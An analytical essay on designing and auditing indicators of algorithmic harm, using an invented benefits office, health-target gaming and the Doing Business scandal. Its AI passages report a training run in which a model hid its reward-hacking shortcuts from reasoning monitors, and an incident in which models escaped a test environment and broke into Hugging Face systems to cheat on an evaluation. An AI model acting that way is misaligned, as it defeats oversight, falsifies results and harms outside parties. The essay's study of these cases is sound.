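After the rollout, the organisation could permanently keep a small random share of cases outside the system. If the benefits office kept handling 5% of claims the old way, that group would include about 4,750 valid claimants a year. That is enough to estimate the 1.4-point effect to within about 0.75 points each year, whichever version of the model the supplier has installed. Amsterdam might have avoided some of its uncertainty over Smart Check this way, if it is true that the model entirely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot.

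Suppliers should have to keep every version they release, together with its settings and cut-offs, and deployers should record which version handled each case. The retention period should match the time the slowest outcome takes to appear, which is several years for breast screening. Depositing old versions with the regulator would address much of any concern suppliers have about security risks or trade secrets.

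The strongest objection to random assignment is that it treats people differently for the sake of research, and benefits claimants, unlike patients in a trial, can't simply decline to take part. The objection has some merit, particularly if one of the two procedures is already known to be worse. But a city that introduces a model district by district also treats people differently, and it learns less about the model's effects. An independent ethics review and a rule for stopping early would be reasonable conditions for random assignment.

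A regulator should not require a trial of a system's effects before acting on a breach that is plain from its design. The Dutch tax authority's risk model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship, and its list of inputs was enough to justify an objection. Waiting for an estimate of how many extra families it had flagged would only have prolonged the harm.

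## Gaming and how to design against it

Gaming means improving an indicator without improving what it stands for. Once a manager's job depends on the benefits office's 8.4% figure, the people who produce it have a reason to lower it, and there may be easier ways to do that than investigating fewer honest claimants.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe how relying on an indicator can undermine it. The economist Charles Goodhart drew his from the British government's failure to control inflation through money supply targets. As Bevan and Hood (2006) quote it in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes, because people change their conduct when they know the data will be used to control them. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in the 1970s, arguing that the more weight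 a number carries in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

Goodhart's law predicts that the benefits office's 8.4% figure will stop tracking the harm once it becomes a target. Under Campbell's law, claimants may also end up worse off. For example, an office with a 30-day limit on investigations could meet it by refusing the claim of anyone who hasn't sent their documents by day 30.

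### Renaming an investigation

Suppose the city promises to lower the rate in this invented example, and the office starts recording most of its investigations as "verification calls". Officials still contact the same people, ask for the same payslips and take just as long to decide.

| Valid claimants | Before | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to prove their claim | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Recorded under "investigations" | 8,000 | 2,850 |
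| Recorded under "verification calls" | 0 | 5,150 |
| Reported rate of wrong investigation | 8.4% | 3.0% |

A second number could make the improvement look real. If staff choose the label at the end of a case, they will probably keep "investigation" for cases where they found something. The count of investigations then falls from 10,000 to 4,850 but still includes all 2,000 irregular claims, so the share that uncover an irregular claim rises from 20% to 41%. The model would appear twice as precise as before, although it selected the same claims.

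Some renaming is honest, because a quick phone call like those in the invented experiment burdens a claimant much less than an investigation does. To distinguish honest renaming from gaming, the indicator has to define the event by what happens to the claimant, for example that the office asked for more evidence or delayed its decision after the model selected the claim. This definition still applies if the office changes the label. But it counts a short call and a long investigation the same way, so the office should publish the length of the delay next to the rate.

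### Five kinds of gaming

From 2001, the English health service published a rating of zero to three stars for each of its organisations (called trusts), based on about 50 targets. Managers of trusts with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood collected evidence of how hospitals and ambulance services responded. *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, by Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues, provides firmer evidence of one kind of gaming, choosing the sample, in American kidney dialysis centres.

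| Kind of gaming | What happened in health care | What the benefits office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining the event | A hospital put trolleys in a hallway and counted them as beds | Call an investigation a verification call |
| Moving the harm out of view | Patients waited in ambulances until the emergency department could see them within four hours | Demand extra documents before it formally accepts a claim |
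| Choosing the sample | Dialysis patients who would lower a centre's score were more likely to leave it | Steer people with complicated incomes towards another benefit |
| Altering the data | Ambulance services recorded responses of more than eight minutes as less than eight | Treat a spelling mistake as an irregularity |
| Serving the measure at the expense of the goal | An eye clinic delayed follow-up appointments to see new patients on time | Refuse any claim still open at the time limit |

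The spelling-mistake trick works because the investigators decide which claims are valid. If they reclassified 3,000 of the 8,000 wrongly investigated claims as irregular, the office would report 5,000 wrong investigations among 92,000 valid claims, or 5.4%.

The most serious harm occurred at the eye clinic. Its waiting-time target covered only new patients, so its figures would have looked like a success even though delays to follow-up appointments caused at least 25 people to lose their vision over two years.

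Gaming was easier to detect in the ambulance services. Where staff record times honestly, a graph of response times declines unevenly past eight minutes. In about a third of services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" the times, such as a spike just below eight minutes. A regulator could look for a similar spike at the benefits office's 30-day limit, using only the opening and closing dates of cases. But a spike can also mean that staff worked harder to finish on time, so the regulator would need to read the files before concluding that staff had gamed the limit.

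The dialysis study relied on yearly changes to the scoring criteria of Medicare, the American public insurer. A patient who would lower a centre's score under one year's rules might not do so under the next, which helps to distinguish centres that drop patients from centres that treat them better. Patients who would lower the score were 14.3–71.5% more likely to switch centres, often in ways suggesting that they hadn't chosen to. Under some conditions, centres also put in more effort.

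Bevan and Hood worry that honest managers will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. An office that reports 8.4% looks nearly three times as bad as a neighbour that harms just as many people but reports 3.0%. If the city's budget depends on the comparison, the honest office will have a strong reason to underreport too.

### The end of *Doing Business*

In the health service, the organisations under scrutiny gamed the indicators, but the organisation compiling an indicator can also game it, as the case of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows. The report ranked countries by how easy their regulations were for companies, and according to the World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020), many governments had used it over 17 years to compare themselves with others.

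After internal reports of irregularities in June 2020, the Bank paused publication of Doing Business and later hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm's *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. According to the finance news site CFO, the changes raised China seven places to 78th. At the time, the Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital. The senior director of its research arm told investigators that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had thanked him, and that he understood this to be for not angering China during those talks. AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021) reports the investigators' conclusion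 that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to alter data. It also reports that Georgieva disagreed with the findings. The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021.

The Bank was separate from every government it ranked, so it would have passed a simple test of independence, but it needed something from its member governments. An independent collector must therefore need nothing from those it assesses. This would rule out, for example, an auditor hoping to sell its next contract to the software company it audits.

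Ranking probably made things worse. When many countries have similar scores, a small change in the data can move one past several others, and the new rank makes news. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes that he had already expressed deep concern about how easily someone could manipulate country rankings. The benefits office's regulator would do better to publish each city's rate with its margin of error than to rank the cities.

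### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Gaming can happen without anyone being dishonest. Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task. Developers can catch some of this by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

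Someone who tracked only the mentions would have thought the problem was more than half solved. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

### Real improvement alongside gaming

None of this shows that targets fail. Reported waits in England fell sharply under the star ratings. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department; by spring 2004, 5.3% did. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported that almost nobody was waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood say they cannot tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data.

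Officially, emergency departments dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported this. Patients may count their wait from an earlier point than hospitals do, which could explain part of the gap. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland before and after the two countries' policies diverged, using the same difference-in-differences method as the two-city example. They estimate that the English regime cut the number of people waiting more than six months for planned treatment by around 20%, and the number waiting a year or more by closer to 60%. The size of the effect differs between published and unpublished data, but every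 source shows a fall relative to Scotland.

Misreporting alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 60%. In 2002, public auditors made spot checks at 41 English trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. That is too few to account for the fall, unless the auditors missed a lot or those three trusts had most of the long waits.

The 2007 data couldn't reveal side effects. A later study by the same team, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010), looked for some and found that hospitals had not diverted activity from less closely monitored care, and that patients were no less healthy when they left hospital. These findings are reassuring about the average hospital but are still compatible with the harm at the eye clinic, since a patient who goes blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment may not appear in figures on patients leaving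 a ward.

So the targets probably shortened waits substantially, but gaming exaggerated the gain and badly hurt some patients. The same pressure seems to have caused both. The target of reaching 75% of the most urgent ambulance calls within eight minutes dated from 1996, yet some services still managed only about 40% in 1999–2000. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that every UK country shared this target but only England built it into star ratings. Once it counted towards the ratings, the worst English service reported nearly 70%. Removing the consequences would take away most of the reason to cheat, but probably also much of the effort to improve.

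The 2010 study suggests that targets may work where people widely agree that performance has to improve. Hardly anyone in a hospital favours long waits. In a benefits office, though, some managers may think that catching 2,000 irregular claims justifies 8,000 wrong investigations, so gaming is probably a bigger risk there.

### Defences and their costs

The patient survey was a useful check because it didn't depend on hospitals' records. The benefits office's regulator could commission a similar survey, asking 2,000 valid claimants whether the office had made them provide more proof after they claimed. If the renaming had changed nothing for claimants, about 168 would answer yes, or 8.4% (±1.2 points), compared with the office's reported 3.0%. Even if response rates were as uneven as in the earlier survey example, which cut the figure to 4.4%, the result would still be clearly above 3.0%.

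This mismatch can be innocent, since some people will count a routine request for a document as an investigation. The regulator should therefore run the survey once before it announces any target and then compare trends. If the survey shows 10% in both years while the office's figure falls from 8.4% to 3.0%, the fall is much more likely to reflect a change in record-keeping than kinder treatment. Surveys are slow and expensive, though.

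A cheaper approach is to pair each indicator with one that the same trick can't improve. The share of investigations that uncover an irregular claim is a bad partner for the rate of wrong investigation, because the renaming improved both. The number of claimants whom the office asked for evidence is a better one, because it would have stayed at 10,000. If an office demands documents before accepting a claim, the partner could be the number of days between a person's first contact and first payment. If it refuses claims at the deadline, the partner could be the share of refusals that appeals overturn. Staff can learn to game both indicators in a pair, but it takes more work and more people have to know about it. Pairing requires extra data, and a longer list of numbers gives managers more chances to point to whichever one improved.

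Random audits are good at catching altered records, even with small samples. If staff have misfiled 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one misfiled case (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample has to come from every claim the model selected, whatever label the office gave it. An auditor who looked only at files marked "investigation" would miss the 5,150 verification calls, much as New York's reviewers of hiring audits saw only employers that had posted an audit.

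Auditors also need a way to distinguish mistakes from fraud, because an office that faces the same penalty for both has a reason to hide its mistakes. The spot checks found errors of some kind at 19 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three.

The choice of auditor also matters. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet supervisors tolerated and even encouraged gaming by factories because they were interested in the same success figures. A city department that has promised voters a lower rate has a similar reason to overlook gaming. Auditors can also learn more by visiting in person. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia which found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee.

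The most contentious defence is to keep some details of the measurement secret until afterwards. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. They illustrate the case for secrecy with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths at doctors' practices would have identified him in 1988 if someone had run it on the records of the time. If he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

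Secrecy fits poorly with human rights monitoring, in which people and institutions are entitled to know the standard others will judge them by. As a compromise, a regulator could publish 20 measures, collect data on all of them, and pick five at random after the year ends to decide which ones count. The office being monitored would know everything it had to do but couldn't safely neglect any of it. The main outcome indicator should be left out of the draw, because monitors need an unbroken series to see whether harm is falling.

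Some AI models can detect a test, so a surprise inspection of a chatbot has to look like ordinary use. Testers who send questions through the company's service also leave a copy in its logs, so they should assume a question is no longer secret once they have used it. Sampling real conversations avoids both problems but reduces users' privacy.

A regulator that can afford only one of these checks should probably choose the yearly survey of claimants, because renaming cases, demanding documents early and altering files would barely change the claimants' answers. The survey would have to include residents who asked about the benefit but never claimed it, to catch an office that steers people away.

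## Who chooses, publishes and contests the indicators

A yearly survey of claimants would make the benefits office's figure of 8.4% much harder to fake, but somebody still has to choose its questions. The figure already reflects several choices. It covers only valid claims, so it leaves out a woman whose claim was irregular because she misread one line of the form. It gives a two-day check and a four-month investigation the same weight, and it doesn't measure how officials treated people. Each choice is defensible, but a councillor who reads "8.4%" in a report has no way of knowing that anyone made them.

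A group of lawyers and anthropologists has made this complaint about global indicators in general, including the UN's human rights indicators. They focus more on who makes the numbers and what happens once people rely on them than on whether the numbers are accurate.

### How choices disappear into numbers

Readers tend to trust that an indicator measures what its name suggests, according to Davis, Kingsbury and Merry's *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012). In one of their examples, a statistician adds the number of people under 15 to the number over 64 and divides by the number aged 15 to 64. Labelling the result a "dependency ratio" makes it look like a measure of dependency, although it counts a working 67-year-old as dependent but not an unemployed 30-year-old.

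Doubts also disappear as figures move up an organisation. The people who collect data know its weak points, but their managers receive a summary and pass on a shorter one. An investigator in the benefits office might be unsure whether a claim was valid but have to tick one box or the other, and the mayor sees only the total.

Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in how three American and British publications covered four well-known indicators, including the World Bank's *Doing Business*, in each one's first year and again in 2004 and 2009. Early articles discussed the indicator itself, while later ones mostly reported a country's score as a fact. The sample is small, and journalists also report GDP without explaining how economists measure it. Still, the finding suggests that the best time to challenge an indicator is before people get used to it.

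Merry, an anthropologist, spent six years studying how experts and officials design global indicators. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), she gives two reasons why they keep measuring the same things. The first, data inertia, is that new data are expensive, so designers build on existing data. The second, expertise inertia, is that people who have designed such measures before have the most say in the next one. At a 2009 meeting in Geneva on measuring violence against women, participants from Italy, Canada and the United States could describe surveys their countries had run, while people from poorer countries that had run none could not speak with the same authority.

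Cost can limit which indicators are available before anyone meets to choose them. In *Human Rights Indicators in Global Governance*, written with the anthropologist AnnJanette Rosga, Satterthwaite (2008) recalls asking an official at a women's ministry why it didn't demand basic statistics broken down by sex. She learned that the national statistics office wanted payment for each one, which the ministry couldn't afford.

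The paper's main concern is that indicators can make a judgement look like a measurement. In 1990 the UN committee that monitors economic, social and cultural rights suggested that states might find benchmarks useful. From 1999 it treated monitoring, including the use of indicators, as a duty under the treaty, but left states to choose the indicators. The committee's most important job in this area became checking how states monitor themselves, and it could do that well while losing sight of whether people have enough to eat.

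Some questions also have no technical answer. Suppose a state with plenty of primary schools has long kept women out of the professions, and it now moves money from primary education to scholarships for women. One education indicator gets worse and another may improve, but neither shows whether the state has met its obligations. Somebody has to judge that, and Satterthwaite and Rosga argue that international human rights law has never settled who. They accept that abolishing indicators would not solve this problem, but they worry that indicators make it look like a shortage of data.

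### Choosing which AI harms to name

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that companies and academics build published lists of AI risks for their own purposes, and that the lists reflect what their makers chose to name, measure and address. They add that if a list treats risk as a property of the model, readers will look for technical fixes and pay less attention to rights, accountability and remedy.

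One of their examples is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in mid-2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, although it identified several human decisions about the test that contributed to the incident.

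A regulator could count how often models escape from tests, or how often companies run tests without adequate containment. Both indicators would include an escape from a poorly contained test, but the first would record it as something the model did and the second as something the company did. The regulator probably needs both to detect new dangers and identify who could have prevented them.

Merry's two kinds of inertia help to explain what developers report. Reuel and colleagues found that developers and outsiders covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than any other social impact. One interviewee said that people know more about how to measure it. Another said that companies fear for their reputations and that toxicity fits how they already manage risk.

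Civil society groups name a different set of harms. MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026), an open letter with 80 endorsers, lists discriminatory outputs, the exploitation of data workers, the environmental effects of new infrastructure, surveillance and military uses. Developers disclose little about data work or environmental effects.

A developer told Reuel's team about playing down bias in the current political climate. In this case, a political judgement led people to say less about bias, which is somewhat different from the critics' concern that indicators turn political questions into technical ones. Readers are even less likely to notice a judgement when its only trace is a missing number. One interview can't show how common this is.

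Official categories contain assumptions too. NIST explains its category of large-scale impacts with the question "Does the system promote human flourishing?" Flourishing might mean income, health, freedom or time with one's family, and each would need a different indicator. The word also encourages people to measure overall benefit, but in a city of a million people, 8,000 wrong investigations by the benefits office would barely change average well-being. NIST's question only describes a category, so people can still argue about what it should mean.

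### The case for counting anyway

Without a published number, an official or a company often decides in private, without open political debate. Merry accepts that indicators reduce private discretion and expose decisions to scrutiny, though they also shift responsibility to the people who design them. If claimants' groups refused to count wrong investigations because counting oversimplifies them, the only figures would come from the city and its software supplier. This has more or less happened with ChatGPT users in crisis, where the best-known estimates are OpenAI's own.

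People with a grievance also use numbers. OHCHR's guide describes how residents of the Seven Towers, high-rise flats in north Belfast, used survey indicators to claim their rights. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the equality body's figures created a legal presumption of discrimination, which individual families would have struggled to establish from their own cases. *Measuring Human Rights* (Rosga and Satterthwaite, 2012) suggests that indicators may help the public put the kind of pressure on governments that advocates have long wanted.

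The two had begun their earlier paper as a mainly sceptical one but became more hopeful, partly because of a meeting about human trafficking indicators that Rosga recorded in her field notes. One participant defended a figure based on press reports: "Who cares? We just use the numbers." Others objected that they all took money from organisations with a stake in the issue, and that monitors could count victims only where services existed to help them. The discussion moved from measurement to who gets help, with someone adding that there were data on a much larger group of exploited migrants, but that the number was too large for the help available.

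Satterthwaite and Rosga acknowledge that not every such conversation goes this way. The participants were advocates and experts, so the meeting shows that professionals can argue politically about numbers, but it doesn't show that trafficked people get a say.

The criticisms don't apply equally to every indicator. Merry distinguishes counts and ratios from composites, which merge several measures into one score. The benefits office's 8.4% is a ratio, so anyone can trace it back to 8,000 people out of 95,000 and dispute either number. A critic of a composite first has to find out what went into it and how much each part counted, so the objections to indicators apply much more strongly to composites.

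### Ranking countries on AI governance

Country rankings usually combine several indicators, and their order can depend heavily on how those indicators are weighted. Suppose an index scores three countries out of 100 on their AI laws, their enforcement, and the remedies open to people harmed by AI.

| | Laws | Enforcement | Remedies | Average, equal weights | Average, enforcement counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
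| Country A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Country B | 60 | 50 | 64 | 58 | 56 |
| Country C | 40 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 59 |

Country A ranks first with equal weights and last if enforcement counts twice. Facts about the three countries don't determine which weights the compiler should use.

The UN's Human Development Index combines health, education and income, and has always weighted them equally. Its creator, Mahbub ul Haq, saw no reason in principle to favour one of them. The economist Amartya Sen, who advised him, at first objected to such a crude composite. As Davis and colleagues recount, Haq answered that they needed "a measure of the same level of vulgarity as GNP", because a single number would get attention.

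A scoring scale can also reflect a theory about which policies work. An index that gives more points for binding rules will rank the EU above Japan, whose AI law is softer. That may be right, but there is little evidence yet on which approach protects people better. Merry finds the same weakness in the US State Department's ranking of countries' efforts against trafficking. The ranking is based on the assumption that prosecuting traffickers works, so it doesn't account for places where families often sell their own members.

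Governments have disputed rankings for decades. In 1991 the UN's development agency ranked countries using a Human Freedom Index built on 40 categories devised by one American academic. Developing countries objected that a UN body shouldn't adopt one person's idea of freedom, and they objected particularly to the inclusion of homosexual activity. The agency replaced the index with one that published only averages for groups of countries, then dropped that after a year because of the backlash. Some of the criticism was fair, since one person's categories are too narrow a basis for judging every country. But some governments also objected to the freedom itself, and a better method would not have satisfied them.

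OHCHR avoids the problem because it does not rank states. In the foreword to its guide, Navi Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, wrote that the indicators are not suitable for that purpose and that devising an indicator is never value-neutral. She also recalled that, on the eve of the Arab Spring, reports were praising economic and social progress in some countries of the region while UN human rights bodies and civil society were describing exclusion and repression.

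Rankings do influence policy, however. Davis and colleagues report that even critics of *Doing Business* seem to agree that it prompted many countries to change their laws. The World Bank used parts of the index in allocating aid. The index was also used in two of the six economic freedom tests set by a US aid agency, which required countries to pass at least three. Georgia made its ranking a priority and later bought newspaper advertisements to publicise its success. The Human Development Index gets plenty of press coverage, but its effect on policy has been mostly indirect, and the EU appears to be the only major multilateral donor that has used its components to allocate aid.

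A ranking of AI governance would probably influence formal law most, which is mainly what *Doing Business* measured. If investment or aid depended on the ranking, governments could climb it by passing AI laws within a year or two. Paying inspectors takes longer and is harder to measure in an index. Compilers who want to influence enforcement would have to score it separately and show that score as prominently as the total.

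Publishers can score countries without ranking them, so that one country can improve without another falling. The Loop's *Measuring human rights* describes one such scale, from the Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which compares each country's results with what is possible at its income. The United States scores 81.3% on the right to health. The 2022 plan for the Global Index on Responsible AI also took countries' resources into account. For AI, publishing a score for each component without a total would get fewer headlines but show ministers much more clearly what to fix.

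### Whether participation changes what gets measured

Merry describes how fourteen survivors of domestic violence, all members of a New York advocacy group, interviewed 75 others about the city's family courts. The women described losing custody of their children to the men who had abused them, poor safety measures in court buildings, and unprofessional judges and lawyers. At about the same time, OHCHR was developing indicators on violence against women for use in any country. These included the share of formal investigations of law enforcement officials that led to discipline or prosecution, and the share of new police, health, education and social work recruits who had completed training on the subject, neither of which would have revealed the custody problem.

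Part of the difference comes from the task, since Merry acknowledges that OHCHR's indicators allow comparisons between countries, which the New York study could not. But custody disputes also arise outside New York, so a global list could have included them if somebody had raised the issue. The case suggests that the people who design a measure affect what it covers, although it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to them and how much to the difference in purpose.

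Outsiders can also change an indicator after publication. One part of *Doing Business* scored countries on how easily firms could hire and fire workers. Trade unions, the International Labour Organization and several members of the US Congress complained that it rewarded countries for removing protections. Congress passed a law directing the Treasury Secretary to press the World Bank for change. In April 2009 the Bank stopped using the indicator in its aid decisions and agreed to give countries better scores for some worker protections. Benefits claimants who contest an indicator are unlikely to have such powerful allies.

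For AI, there are so far more warnings than evidence. Reuel and colleagues point out that if evaluators don't consult the people affected, their measurements may reflect their own assumptions. Bias tests that recognise only two genders, for example, leave out non-binary people.

The benefits office could test the effect of participation cheaply. It would ask its own statisticians and investigators to propose ten outcome indicators, then randomly pick 40 people it had wrongly investigated and split them into two panels. One panel would see the staff's list before proposing its own ten, and the other would start from its members' experiences. If the second panel's list shared seven indicators with the staff's, participation would have added three. If the first panel's list shared all ten, the office would learn that showing people a draft is a poor way to find out what they would have chosen.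 A close match between all three lists would also be useful, because the city could then defend its indicators as ones that claimants had independently picked.

### Rules for choosing and changing indicators

Affected people should therefore meet before experts draft anything. The panel for the benefits office should include both people the office investigated and eligible residents who never claimed, because the two groups have different complaints. It also needs its own statistician, since Davis and colleagues suggest giving people governed by indicators the expertise to contest them. It should have money to collect at least one new kind of data, because otherwise data inertia will limit its choice to indicators that existing data can support.

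MAP-AI calls for AI rules that deeply involve people from outside companies, partly to guard against regulatory capture. The same reasoning suggests that the software company should give evidence to the panel but not vote. The panel would decide what to measure. The elected council should decide in public whether 8.4% is acceptable, because that is a political question.

The city should publish its reason for adopting or rejecting each indicator. The reasons for rejection are probably more useful. For example, claimants might propose measuring how many people borrow money during an investigation, and the city might reject this because it has no data. Publishing that reason would make clear that the city did not reject the indicator as unimportant, and a university or charity might then pay for a survey.

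Outsiders also need access to the data behind the figures. In 2008 the World Bank's own evaluators criticised *Doing Business* for revealing too little about how its staff built the indicators, and for having no systematic way of validating the information. Improper changes to editions published about a decade later led to the report's end, and outside checks might have made those changes harder to hide. The benefits office can't publish its case files, because dates and postcodes could identify people. It could publish totals for each month, group and model version, and let accredited researchers examine the full records in a secure setting.

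Anyone, including the city, should be able to challenge a figure and get a written answer by a fixed date, but the body that publishes the figures should have the final say on corrections. When more than 40 countries commented on the UN's development indicators in 2011, many complained about the latest report, and several statistical agencies said that nobody had consulted them. The UN agency's board backed more consultation with statisticians while protecting the report's editorial independence. This balance is sensible because the party under scrutiny often knows the data best and has the most to gain from changing it.

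Every indicator also needs a review date. Merry finds that global indicators often take two or three decades to settle, after which critics often manage only to add a variable. AI systems change too quickly for that, so a review every two years seems reasonable. A new definition could break the series, but the office can avoid this by calculating both versions for a year.

Suppose the panel decides to protect people like the woman who misread her form. Of the 5,000 irregular claims in the invented city, 1,000 are honest mistakes that barely affected the payment, and the office investigated 500 of them. Counting those 500 investigations as wrongful raises the share of people wrongly investigated from 8.4% to 8.9% (8,500 of 96,000). If both figures are published, readers should not mistake the change in definition for worse treatment.
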